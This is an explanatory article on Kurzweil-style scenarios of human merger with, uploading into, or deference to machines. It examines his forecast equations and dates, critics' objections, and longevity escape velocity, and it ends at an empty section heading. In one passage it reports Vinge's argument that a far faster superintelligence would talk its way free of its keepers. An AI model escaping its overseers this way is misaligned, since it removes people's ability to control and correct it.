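# Scenarios in which humans merge with or defer to machines to live longer

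## The scenarios and who proposed them

Some futurists expect that advanced computers could help people alive today live far beyond the present human lifespan. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and researcher at Google who has published forecasts with specific dates since the 1990s. He and others with this hope have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which far surpasses people in almost every such task. They differ over how closely people must join with these machines. Some would connect their minds to the machines, some would transfer their minds into them entirely, and others would remain as they are and let the machines make decisions and provide for them.

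### Merger, uploading and deference

Merger means joining a human mind to computers so closely that the two work as one mind. It would need a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain, sends signals into it, or both. Kurzweil proposes nanobots, hypothetical robots small enough to travel through capillaries and work on single cells, which would enter the brain and connect it to computers in the cloud. In a 2025 NPR interview, which WRVO ran as *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?*, he said people would then be unsure whether a thought came from their biological or their computational intelligence.

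A brain connected to the cloud would still depend on a heart and a blood supply, so the connection alone would not make a person live longer. In Kurzweil's scenario, other nanobots would fight infections and cancer and take over from failing organs. He also expects the non-biological share of the mind to grow until, as he told WNYC Studios, it will "predominate". If it did, people would lose less and less of themselves as their brain tissue decayed.

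Kurzweil sometimes uses "merge" much more loosely. Talking to Observer in September 2025, he traced merging back to the first person who used a stick to reach a high branch, and he counted the smartphone as a recent example. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he described AI as one more way in which humans expand how they think. In this sense, people merged with technology long ago, and merging doesn't imply a longer life. Only the strict forecast, that a single mind will run on tissue and computers together, needs evidence. It also carries a risk that the loose usage hides. In the Fortune article, the philosopher Susan Schneider warned that people who enhance themselves too far may end their own lives without knowing it.

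Uploading, also called whole-brain emulation, means copying or transferring a mind to a computer by emulating its brain. It would extend life through backup copies. In *After Life*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1989) compared the stored mind to a program on tape. If an accident destroys the machine running a person's mind, someone can load the tape into a blank computer, and the person resumes without the experiences gained since the last copy. With enough copies in enough places, he wrote, permanent death "would be highly unlikely". The argument rests on patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues. People who reject this view would say that the original person died and the upload is only a good replica.

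A digital twin is much weaker than an upload, because it imitates what a person has said and written, while an upload would have to reproduce the workings of the brain itself. Kurzweil expects realistic simulations of particular people by the end of this decade, built from the messages, photographs and videos that people leave online. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, he calls this "You 2". In July 2026 his company announced a twin of him, RAI, which Kurzweil Technologies' *Ray Kurzweil Unveils RAI* (2026) described as built from his knowledge and reasoning.

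Deference is willingly letting machines make decisions that people used to make. The person remains a separate being with an ordinary body and brain, and lives longer because a more capable system looks after both. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) imagined this as the best outcome for people who decline to change themselves, with benign treatment and perhaps "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". He doubted that anyone could enforce such treatment. He argued that a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would find a way to talk itself free, and that a machine with rules strict enough to be safe would lose out to less restricted competitors.

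In the mildest proposal, AI would speed up medicine until it reached longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least as much remaining life expectancy each year as a person loses by ageing. This would require no implant or upload, but it would still involve some deference to machines. Kurzweil told Observer that simulated trials would replace slow and risky clinical ones, so patients would be taking drugs largely on the basis of computer simulations.

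### From Bernal to Kurzweil

The hope of outliving the body inside a machine is older than the electronic computer. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal proposed that a person could live on as a brain housed in machinery. After sixty to a hundred and twenty years of ordinary life, surgeons would move the brain into a rigid cylinder. An artificial heart, lung and digestive system would keep it supplied with blood, and attached instruments would extend its senses and serve as limbs. Bernal thought this would postpone death by three hundred or perhaps a thousand years. To extend life further, he proposed connecting brains into a compound mind. As its older members died, they would be replaced by newer ones who already shared most of their memories. He asked readers to take the details as a fable, but in a later chapter he gave the general scheme "about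 an even chance" of coming true.

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, added the idea of a machine that could improve machines. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought the survival of the species depended on building such a machine early, but his argument does not involve people merging with it.

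Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), from which he adapted *After Life*, added a procedure for moving the mind out of the brain: a robot surgeon replaces the brain, layer by layer, with a simulation. Moravec considered putting a living brain into a robot body, much as Bernal had, but rejected the idea because it would preserve the "limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain". He also rejected genetic engineering, because an engineered superhuman made of protein would be "a second-rate kind of robot". He was concerned as much with keeping up with machines as with survival. His *Dualism Through Reductionism* presents mind transfer as the answer to an "annoying certainty" that machines will overtake people in every area, and in *After Life* he wrote that long life loses much of its point for someone who can only watch this happen.

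Vinge's 1993 essay added the claim that the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence limits foresight, and it gave a date for that arrival. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: computers that "wake up", networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The interface route amounts to merging with machines. Vinge called the wider approach intelligence amplification and thought it probably easier than building a mind from nothing, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He had also hoped to find it safer, but no longer claimed this by the end of the essay. Amplified individuals could form a "sinister elite", and they would carry an evolved taste for deadly competition that a newly designed mind might lack.

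Bernal, Moravec and Vinge each described forms of very long life in which the original self might not last. Bernal's immortal is a group. Moravec expected people to trade memories and skills so freely that in the long run each would "remember mostly other people's experiences". Vinge argued that a mind of fixed capacity would end up repeating itself like a tape loop after a few thousand years, so an immortal would have to keep growing. He wondered what fellow-feeling the later being could have with the person it began as. All three accepted these changes to the self, so "living for ever" in the older literature seldom means that a recognisable individual goes on indefinitely.

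Kurzweil's three main books on the subject attached dates to this speculation. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted human-level AI by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added 2045 as the date of the singularity and made merger with machines its central theme. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeated both dates for readers who had by then used AI chatbots, and said longevity escape velocity was near.

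### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil predicts that human and machine intelligence will have fused by 2045, a point he calls the Singularity. By then, intelligence will have grown about a millionfold, according to the publisher Penguin's summary of his 2024 book. He expects AI to reach the human level by 2029 and become superintelligent during the 2030s, when nanobots will begin to link brains to the cloud. Mediafax adds a stage in the 2040s and 2050s, when people redesign their bodies for strength and endurance. Kurzweil extrapolates the dates from long-run growth in computing.

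Kurzweil has kept two of these dates, 2029 and 2045, since 2005. In a podcast quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said of AGI, "I still predict 2029", although Elon Musk was by then saying 2026. He told Science Friday of 2045, "I'm sticking with that prediction." The event he predicts for 2029 has varied. In the 2005 book it was a computer passing the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. At other times he has spoken of human-level intelligence or AGI, which many researchers regard as a harder standard.

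Kurzweil's estimate of how much intelligence will increase in 2045 has also varied. He told WNYC Studios that the intelligence of the whole human and machine civilisation would multiply a billionfold, but he now gives a figure of a million. The first figure may measure a civilisation and the second human minds, so he has not necessarily lowered his estimate. Neither figure has an agreed scale. The 2005 book tied its billion to the computing power that a thousand dollars would buy, and calculations per second are a poor measure of intelligence. In 2045 it would be much harder to check the multiple than to check whether people had cloud-connected brains.

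Kurzweil's predicted dates for medical advances have slipped. In his 2024 book he predicted longevity escape velocity by 2030, as Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) reported, but a year later he told Observer that it would be roughly 2032. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, and *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, notes that this does not seem to have worked out. His computing dates have stayed steady, though repeating a date for twenty years is not evidence for it before the date arrives. The medical dates matter more to anyone who wants to live longer, and they have the weaker record.

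### Three meanings of "singularity"

Much confusion about these scenarios comes from the word "singularity". Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, separated three ideas that people often conflate when they use it.

Accelerating change is the idea that technology speeds up because each advance helps produce the next. In its strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when inventions will arrive, and Yudkowsky names Kurzweil as its leading advocate. The intelligence explosion is Good's idea that a person or machine that becomes smarter can use the gain to become smarter again. In the strong form, each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and progress soon runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The event horizon is Vinge's idea that prediction fails once minds greater than ours exist, just as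 predicting a champion chess computer's moves would require playing as well as it does. Yudkowsky credits Vinge with coining the term "singularity", though Vinge quoted an earlier use by the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity".

The modest forms of the three ideas support one another, but the strong forms conflict, as Yudkowsky pointed out. A forecaster who extends today's curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI assumes both that the AI's actions are predictable and that it will not speed up progress. Kurzweil's timetable is open to this objection because it puts superintelligence in the 2030s, followed by about a decade of orderly growth up to 2045. Change in that decade could be far faster than the curve allows if Good was right, and if Vinge was right, nobody can predict what will happen in it, including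 whether anyone will live longer.

None of the three requires people to merge with machines. Computing power could grow exponentially without anyone connecting a brain to it, so Kurzweil has to forecast merger separately. Good's machines improve one another without human involvement, although Yudkowsky's version also allows for people with brain interfaces designing better ones. Vinge's horizon appears whichever of his four routes comes first. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly therefore only partly supports the merger scenario, since it also fits a future in which machines advance without people changing.

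The main scenarios differ in what they ask of the person and in how firmly their proponents have dated them.

| Scenario | What the human does | What the machine does | How life is lengthened | Date claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led medicine | Takes the treatments and stays biological | Searches for drugs and simulates trials | Slower ageing, later none | About 2032 (Kurzweil, in Observer) |
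| Brain in a machine | Gives up the body after an ordinary lifetime | Feeds the brain and supplies senses and limbs | Replacement of the ageing body | None (Bernal) |
| Merger | Accepts nanobots or implants that link the brain to the cloud | Thinks as part of the same mind and repairs tissue | Repair, and a growing share of the mind outside the brain | 2030s for the link, 2045 for the millionfold gain (Kurzweil) |
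| Uploading | Exchanges the brain for an emulation of it | Runs the emulation and stores copies | Backup copies | Technology ready by 2040 (Kurzweil's 2005 book) |
| Deference | Hands over decisions and remains a separate being | Decides, and cares for people | Care by machines | None for longer life; superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 (Vinge) |

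## How Kurzweil derives his dates

Kurzweil calculates his dates, which most forecasters in this field do not try to do. He starts from the law of accelerating returns, his strong version of accelerating change, in which technology as a whole grows exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) applied this to all evolution, biological as well as technological, because the better methods produced at one stage become the tools for the next. A process that becomes more cost-effective also attracts more money, which speeds it up further. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring around 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Nobody can check that figure, because progress in general has no unit. Kurzweil bases his mathematics on a measurable quantity, the number of calculations per second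 that a fixed sum of money buys.

### The equations

The model follows two quantities over time. V is the computing power that a given sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, since people who know more build better machines. He also assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, since better machines help people find things out. Together these give

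dW/dt = kW

where k is a constant. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(kt), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. Computing power rises in step with it and doubles at fixed intervals, much as in Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

The historical record did not quite fit. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time itself had shortened, from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and then to about one year. He explained this by adding the money that people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. If spending grows as e^(gt), the equation becomes dW/dt = ke^(gt)W, and its solution is

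W = W₀ exp((k/g)(e^(gt) − 1))

This is a double exponential, in which the growth rate also grows exponentially. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil fitted such a curve to the twentieth-century machines, with the growth rate rising by about 1.2 per cent a year.

Neither equation ever reaches infinity. To do so, knowledge would have to grow faster than in proportion to itself, as in dW/dt = kW². The solution is then W = W₀/(1 − kW₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(kW₀). Kurzweil considers this case in the appendix and rejects it, because a world with finite matter and energy can hardly contain infinite knowledge and because the double exponential matches the data. Moravec reaches infinity with a small change of assumption. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, he supposed that knowledge increases the number of computers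 as well as the power of each one, so total computing power grows as W². Kurzweil's curve stays finite because he makes spending depend on the date instead of on knowledge.

The table compares these rules and a slower one in which discoveries become harder to make as knowledge accumulates. In every row, W starts at 1 and k is 0.02. Where spending grows, it grows by 1.2 per cent a year.

| Assumption | Equation | W after 50 years |
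|---|---|---|
| Discoveries become harder | dW/dt = k√W | 2.25 |
| Growth in proportion to knowledge | dW/dt = kW | 2.7 |
| The same, with growing spending | dW/dt = ke^(gt)W | 3.9 |
| Growth in proportion to knowledge squared | dW/dt = kW² | Infinite |

The finite curves are still fairly close together after half a century, and a forecaster with noisy data could easily mistake one for another, but they move enormously far apart over a longer period. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil regards the exponential trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable, but the equations only show what follows if his assumptions about knowledge and spending continue to hold.

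Kurzweil's Singularity is not a singularity in the mathematical sense. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh contrasts 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, with 2^t, whose slope always stays finite, and notes that many proponents argue only for the second kind of growth. Kurzweil had already conceded in 2001 that growth would stay finite and would look like a rupture only to people with unenhanced minds. Since 2045 does not correspond to any special feature of the curve, he has to choose a threshold and read off the year in which the curve crosses it.

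### From computing power to 2029 and 2045

The threshold depends on an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By 2005 he was using 10¹⁶ as the amount needed to reproduce what each region of the brain does. On his fitted curve, $1,000 buys that much computing in about 2023, and one cent buys it in 2037. In 2049, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second, the capacity of ten billion brains.

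In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put the first of these milestones at 2020, three years before the date in the book's appendix. Both dates were too early. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the leading consumer graphics card of 2023, cost about $1,600 and performed roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ low-precision calculations per second, the kind neural networks use. A thousand dollars therefore bought about a twenty-fifth of the computing power the curve projected. Given how steep the curve is, that shortfall amounts to a delay of four or five years.

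A computer with the capacity of a brain still needs the right software, so Kurzweil's 2029 date depends on both hardware and software. He expected researchers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, and he thought scientists would have effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s. Allowing a few more years to combine hardware and software, he arrived at human-level AI by the end of the decade. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the book's argument step by step, finds that although Kurzweil says understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, he never compares its speed with that of hardware, so it is unclear whether the software would be ready in time.

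For 2045, he compares machines with the whole of humanity:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world by then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000. One year's new machines can therefore perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as all living human brains.
3. Kurzweil does not count this as the Singularity, because it does not expand intelligence profoundly enough.
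4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. One year's new machines then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and he considers that profound enough.

The derivation depends on its last threshold, when machines have a billion times humanity's combined capacity, and AI Impacts could find no reason for choosing that figure. Machines might already transform the world if they matched humanity's combined capacity in the early 2030s. The billionfold threshold works better as an upper limit, a point by which something drastic should have happened.

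The growth between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s is also much steeper than anything Kurzweil had observed. To get from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in about thirteen years, computing per dollar would have to double thirty times, or roughly every five months. Even from his more generous starting figure of 10²⁰, which assumes specialised chips and the use of idle machines on the internet, the doubling time would be about eight months. In 2005 he put the actual doubling time at a year. At that rate, starting from the lower figure, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second in the early 2060s. The curve in his appendix, which does steepen, reaches that level in 2049. For 2045, it puts the capacity of the year's new machines at about 25 million times that of humanity, well short of a billion.

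Kurzweil argued that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power would hardly change his dates, and this is true if computing grows along the curve he projected. He calculated that simulating the important details of every neuron and connection would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times his main figure. A thousandfold increase is ten doublings, so the effect on the date depends on how long each doubling takes.

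| Pace of growth | Delay if the brain needs 1,000 times more computing |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's fitted curve | Brain for $1,000 moves from 2023 to about 2031; all human brains for $1,000 from 2049 to 2055 |
| Doubling every year | 10 years |
| Doubling every two years | 20 years |

Kurzweil's argument therefore relies on fast growth both to produce the dates and to make the uncertainty in them look small. A twenty-year delay is trivial in the history of technology, but a seventy-year-old who hopes new technology will save them would probably die before it arrived.

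### Whether the exponential can last

The oldest objection is that exponential growth always runs out of some resource. Rabbits in a new habitat, for example, multiply until they have eaten the food, and then their numbers level off. Kurzweil accepts this for any single technology, and in 2001 he predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he argues that a new technology takes over when an old one levels off. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he pointed out that computing had gone through four paradigms before the integrated circuit: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He said the computing that a dollar buys had risen a trillionfold over a century, with no visible effect from the Depression or either world war. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next, and he thought the physical limits of matter and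 energy were a couple of centuries away.

Kurzweil's argument that a new computing technology will replace each one that runs out is a good answer to anyone who equates the end of Moore's law with the end of progress in computing. It is weaker as a guarantee that progress will continue. His equations contain no term for a technology running out or a successor arriving, so the belief that a successor will always arrive rests on four past transitions. Kurzweil compares technological progress to a gas, which behaves regularly as a whole even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. But a gas is regular because it contains an immense number of nearly identical molecules, while computing has had only five paradigms.

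The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the ceiling is close. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, uses the logistic equation, in which growth is proportional both to what a process has already achieved and to what remains. Its solution is an S-curve:

X(t) = M/(1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Well before the midpoint, this curve is indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis calculated that the two differ by 15 per cent once the process has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, which leaves room for only about a sevenfold increase. In one of his examples, an exponential fitted cumulative American oil production well from 1859 to 1951, although production had already reached 7 per cent of its eventual ceiling by the early 1930s. If computing is also at 7 to 13 per cent of its ceiling, it can grow only by a factor of seven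 to fourteen, which rules out a billionfold increase.

Exponential growth does not show how close computing is to its ceiling, because computing at a millionth of its ceiling would look just as exponential as computing at a tenth. Modis argues that a process below 10 per cent of its potential cannot yet have a serious effect on society, but he supports this largely with an analogy to tree seedlings that rabbits can still eat. His fits to world population show how hard it is to infer a ceiling from an early curve. The curve fitted to data from 1900 onwards flattens during this century, while the one fitted to data going back to the time of Christ gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent. He also expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18 per cent of people to a ceiling of 33 per cent within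 ten years, with a further wave at some later time. By 2022, about two thirds of the world's population was online.

Modis's better reply to the argument from successive technologies is that a series of small S-curves can itself form a large one. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, Italy built its railways in three waves, and both series ended. Modis says that Kurzweil seems unaware of this, but this is unfair because Kurzweil accepts that an outer limit exists. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits him with knowing that every apparent exponential is really some other curve. Modis and Kurzweil disagree about how far away that limit is, which can't be determined from the shape of the curve so far.

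### The milestones of history

Kurzweil also finds acceleration over much longer periods. Life took billions of years to produce its first cells, humans took tens of thousands to develop fire and the wheel, and the World Wide Web spread within a decade. Such lists are common in this literature. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, mentions the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of the cosmos, which runs from complex cells through vertebrates, mammals and primates to *Homo sapiens*.

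Critics object that the compilers of these lists choose the milestones. Sagan's list follows a single line of descent that ends with humans, so its entries naturally come closer together towards the end. Recent inventions are also better documented and easier to remember than ancient ones, and an author who counts the Web as a milestone may pass over a comparable change ten thousand years ago.

Modis tried to reduce the bias by pooling lists from twelve sources and adding his own. Pooling removes one author's quirks but not a bias that all thirteen share. Even so, the result does not clearly favour Kurzweil. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, Modis fitted an S-curve to the combined milestones and placed the fastest change around 1990, with a slowdown to follow. He also calculated that if the exponential version were true, 2025 alone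 would contain more milestones than the entire twentieth century. Few people would say that it did, although counting smaller events would raise the total.

The American historian Henry Adams set an awkward precedent for Kurzweil in 1904, when he noticed that coal output kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that Adams later predicted progress would become almost vertical by 2025 at the latest. They argue that disputes over such forecasts are mostly about how people read history and much less about technical facts. This seems right for the milestones, but it is less fair to the record of computing per dollar, which anyone can check.

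### From computing to intelligence

Even if computing continues to grow as Kurzweil expects, intelligence might not grow with it. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in a 2011 essay that science has a "complexity brake". The further researchers go into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. In the equations, a given amount of computing would yield less and less new knowledge, as in the slowest row of the first table. Kurzweil replies that working models of the brain follow closely behind the scanning data, which double every year. AI Impacts concludes that nobody can settle this without better measures of progress in neuroscience. Allen's objection is strong against a forecast that relies on reverse-engineering the brain, but much weaker if engineers can build human-level AI without understanding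 the brain.

Walsh also argues that speed alone does not amount to greater intelligence, since a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He shows that a machine could keep improving itself forever and still improve only by a limited amount. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, the total, 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, never exceeds 2. Some problems also become harder faster than computers improve. If each extra item in a puzzle doubles the work, a computer twice as powerful can handle only one more item.

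These arguments show that runaway growth is not inevitable, but they don't show that it is unlikely. Walsh's claim that AI systems do not improve their own learning methods also relied on the state of the field in 2016, when people had made every advance in those methods, so it is a weak argument a decade later. He expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, between about 2046 and 2056, which is close to Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, but he disagreed with Kurzweil about what would happen next.

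### How the predictions have turned out

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong, and counted the first two groups as successes, for a rate of 86 per cent. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the book's predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, and they gave Kurzweil a far lower score for 2009. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, the volunteers marked more than half as plainly false.

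The outside grades deserve more weight than Kurzweil's own, because he had an obvious interest in the result and many of his predictions are loose enough to be read generously. A decline in accuracy between 2009 and 2019 would be expected if his forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. The 2019 predictions looked twenty years ahead, and in 2005 he placed the Singularity forty years away.

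Kurzweil's forecasts have missed by more in biotechnology and nanotechnology than in computing. In 2005 he expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. In the same text he wrote that biotechnology would peak in the 2010s, by which time medicine would overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing, but it did neither. He expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s, with nanobots that correct errors in DNA and cheap table-top machines that make almost any product from raw materials. Neither exists yet, though most of the decade has passed.

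Kurzweil could point to real trends in both fields. Scientists took fourteen years to sequence HIV and 31 days to sequence the SARS virus, and engineers were shrinking device components by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension. But sequencing only reads a genome, while a cure has to change what happens in the body. Engineers with small enough components would still have to build a robot that can find its way through a capillary and repair a cell.

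Computing accelerates because engineers use computers to design better computers, and this loop is the only justification for the equation dW/dt = kW. Medicine has no such loop, since a better heart drug does not help anyone invent the next one. Faster computers speed up medicine only where a lack of computation is slowing it down. Kurzweil believes that everything important will eventually become information technology, and his plan to replace clinical trials with simulations would remove the slowest step that computers do not yet control. Until simulations can predict what a drug does over years in a living person, the pace of medicine will depend on how long patients take to respond.

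## Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil expects continuing medical progress, rather than a single treatment, to overcome ageing. Someone who is seventy today would only have to survive until medicine reached longevity escape velocity, after which each year would bring enough progress to keep them alive through the next. Anyone can calculate the required rate of progress from the life expectancies that governments publish.

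### How much medicine would have to add

Let e(a, t) be the remaining life expectancy of someone aged a in year t. That person is at escape velocity if

e(a + 1, t + 1) ≥ e(a, t)

In words, a year later and a year older, the person can expect at least as many further years as before.

In the 2023 figures of the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, an American man of 60 has 21.79 years left on average and a man of 61 has 21.04, so he loses 0.75 years of life expectancy as he ages by one year. The loss is less than a full year because a man who reaches 61 has survived the risk of dying at 60, which raises his expected age at death from 81.79 to 82.04. To keep him at escape velocity, medicine would have to add nine months to the life expectancy of 61-year-olds within a year. Kurzweil usually speaks of getting back a full year for each year lived, which is slightly more than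 necessary.

| Age | Years left (men) | Years left at the next birthday (men) | Gain needed in a year (men) | Gain needed in a year (women) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 47.50 | 46.60 | 10.8 months | 11.4 months |
| 45 | 34.21 | 33.34 | 10.4 months | 10.9 months |
| 60 | 21.79 | 21.04 | 9.0 months | 10.0 months |
| 75 | 11.42 | 10.80 | 7.4 months | 8.3 months |
| 90 | 4.11 | 3.80 | 3.7 months | 4.3 months |

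Older people need fewer extra months, but those months are a larger share of their remaining life expectancy. The share is about 2 per cent for a man of 30 and about 8 per cent for a man of 90.

In *Escape Velocity*, the British gerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) put the threshold at a fall in death rates of about 10 per cent a year at every age. He chose that figure because the risk of dying rises by roughly that much with each year of age, at the ages when most people die. In the Social Security table, a man's risk rises by 8 per cent between 60 and 61 and by 11 per cent between 80 and 81. If medicine cuts death rates as fast as ageing raises them, a person's risk stays level.

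People would still die eventually even if their risk of death stopped rising with age. A man whose risk stayed at 1.1 per cent a year, the level for a 60-year-old, would live another 88 years on average. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, discussed in a later section, gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years because it holds the risk at the level of a healthy young adult. Kurzweil accepts the general point in *Κορυφαίος μελλοντολόγος προβλέπει* (2026), an account of his forecasts in the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ, where he notes that a ten-year-old with decades ahead could die tomorrow.

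Escape velocity also has to last, because a brief spell can mean very little. According to the 2021 version of the same table, in the Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table*, a boy of 15 had 59.16 years left. In 2023, at 17, he had 59.51. A man who was 60 in 2021 lost only about six weeks of remaining life expectancy over the same two years. Ageing had not slowed during this time. Deaths from Covid-19 had lowered life expectancy in 2021, and it recovered as those deaths fell.

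### De Grey's argument and Kurzweil's bridges

De Grey's 2004 paper used the phrase "actuarial escape velocity". The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) credits him with coining "longevity escape velocity" in 2004, and he was certainly using it by 2007. He was replying to gerontologists who expected drugs to lengthen life by 20 or 30 per cent at most. He agreed with them about drugs that mimic a low-calorie diet, but thought doctors could also repair the damage that ageing leaves behind. He sorted this damage into seven types, such as the harmful by-products that build up in and around cells.

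Repair matters to the argument because it can be repeated. If the first repair treatments made healthy life 30 per cent longer, recipients would gain about twenty years, during which researchers could improve the treatments. The same people could then receive the better versions. De Grey compared this to jumping off a cliff with a jet pack, which only delays the landing unless it is strong enough to carry the jumper upwards.

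If longevity escape velocity were reached, small differences in age would lead to large differences in lifespan. People who were already frail when the first treatments arrived would probably live only 20 or 30 years longer than their parents, because they would spend many years at high risk of dying. People slightly younger would never become that frail. De Grey calculated that if death rates fell by 10 per cent a year indefinitely, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

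The argument's weak point is the claim that life could be extended indefinitely. People who have lived to 130 may develop forms of damage that nobody has seen before, and researchers would have to find and fix each one before it became fatal. De Grey believed that research would stay ahead because it would be intense and researchers would have plenty of warning. One success would not establish this, because every later round of treatment would also have to arrive on time.

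De Grey's forecasts were more cautious than his reputation suggests. In 2004 he thought effective human treatments were at least 25 and possibly 100 years away, which meant 2029 at the earliest. He was bolder about mice, and thought it highly probable that within ten years researchers would treble the remaining lifespan of mice already two thirds of the way through a normal life, if the work received perhaps $100 million a year. His programme never had that much money, and no laboratory has produced such mice in the two decades since. In *Modest and dramatic human life extension* (de Grey, 2006), he wrote that the step from mice to people "might be only a couple of decades", and in *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future* (de Grey, 2007), he again expected success within a few decades.

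Kurzweil reached a similar idea through what he calls bridges. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), which he wrote with the physician Terry Grossman, the first bridge is diet, exercise, supplements and existing medicine. These are supposed to keep a person alive until the second bridge, biotechnology, which is supposed to do the same until the third, nanotechnology. His 2024 book adds a fourth, digital backup of the mind. Gander's *When Twilight Becomes Sunrise* quotes as the central idea a passage that places escape velocity between the second and third bridges. In that passage, research adds a year of life expectancy annually, which gives nanomedicine time to deal with whatever remains of ageing. Kurzweil's version therefore needs a technology that does not yet exist, whereas de Grey claimed that his repairs could be improved without further conceptual breakthroughs.

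### Kurzweil's dates for escape velocity

Kurzweil's first deadline for longevity escape velocity was 2011. In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, he wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human longevity every year and would be adding more than a year annually within ten years. American life expectancy at 65 rose from 17.6 years in 2001 to 18.9 in 2011, or about a month and a half per year, according to *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026), a collection of figures from Social Security's actuaries.

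He later settled on 2029. He gave that date to Playboy in 2016, and in March 2024 he told the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners that people would "go backwards in time" after 2029. Business Today's *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever?* (2026) reported in June that he now expects escape velocity by 2032, but many articles still present 2029 as his current view.

| When Kurzweil said it | Where | Date for escape velocity | Years away |
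|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Essay on accelerating returns | About 2011 | 10 |
| 2016 | Playboy interview | About 2029 | 13 |
| March 2024 | Bessemer interview | 2029 | 5 |
| 2024 | *The Singularity Is Nearer* | By 2030 | 6 |
| September 2025 | Observer interview | About 2032 | 7 |
| June 2026 | Talk reported by Business Today | 2032 | 6 |

Although a three-year slip is small for a forecast of this kind, it happened within about two years, so the predicted date for escape velocity was no closer in 2026 than in early 2024.

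### Whether medicine already gives back four months a year

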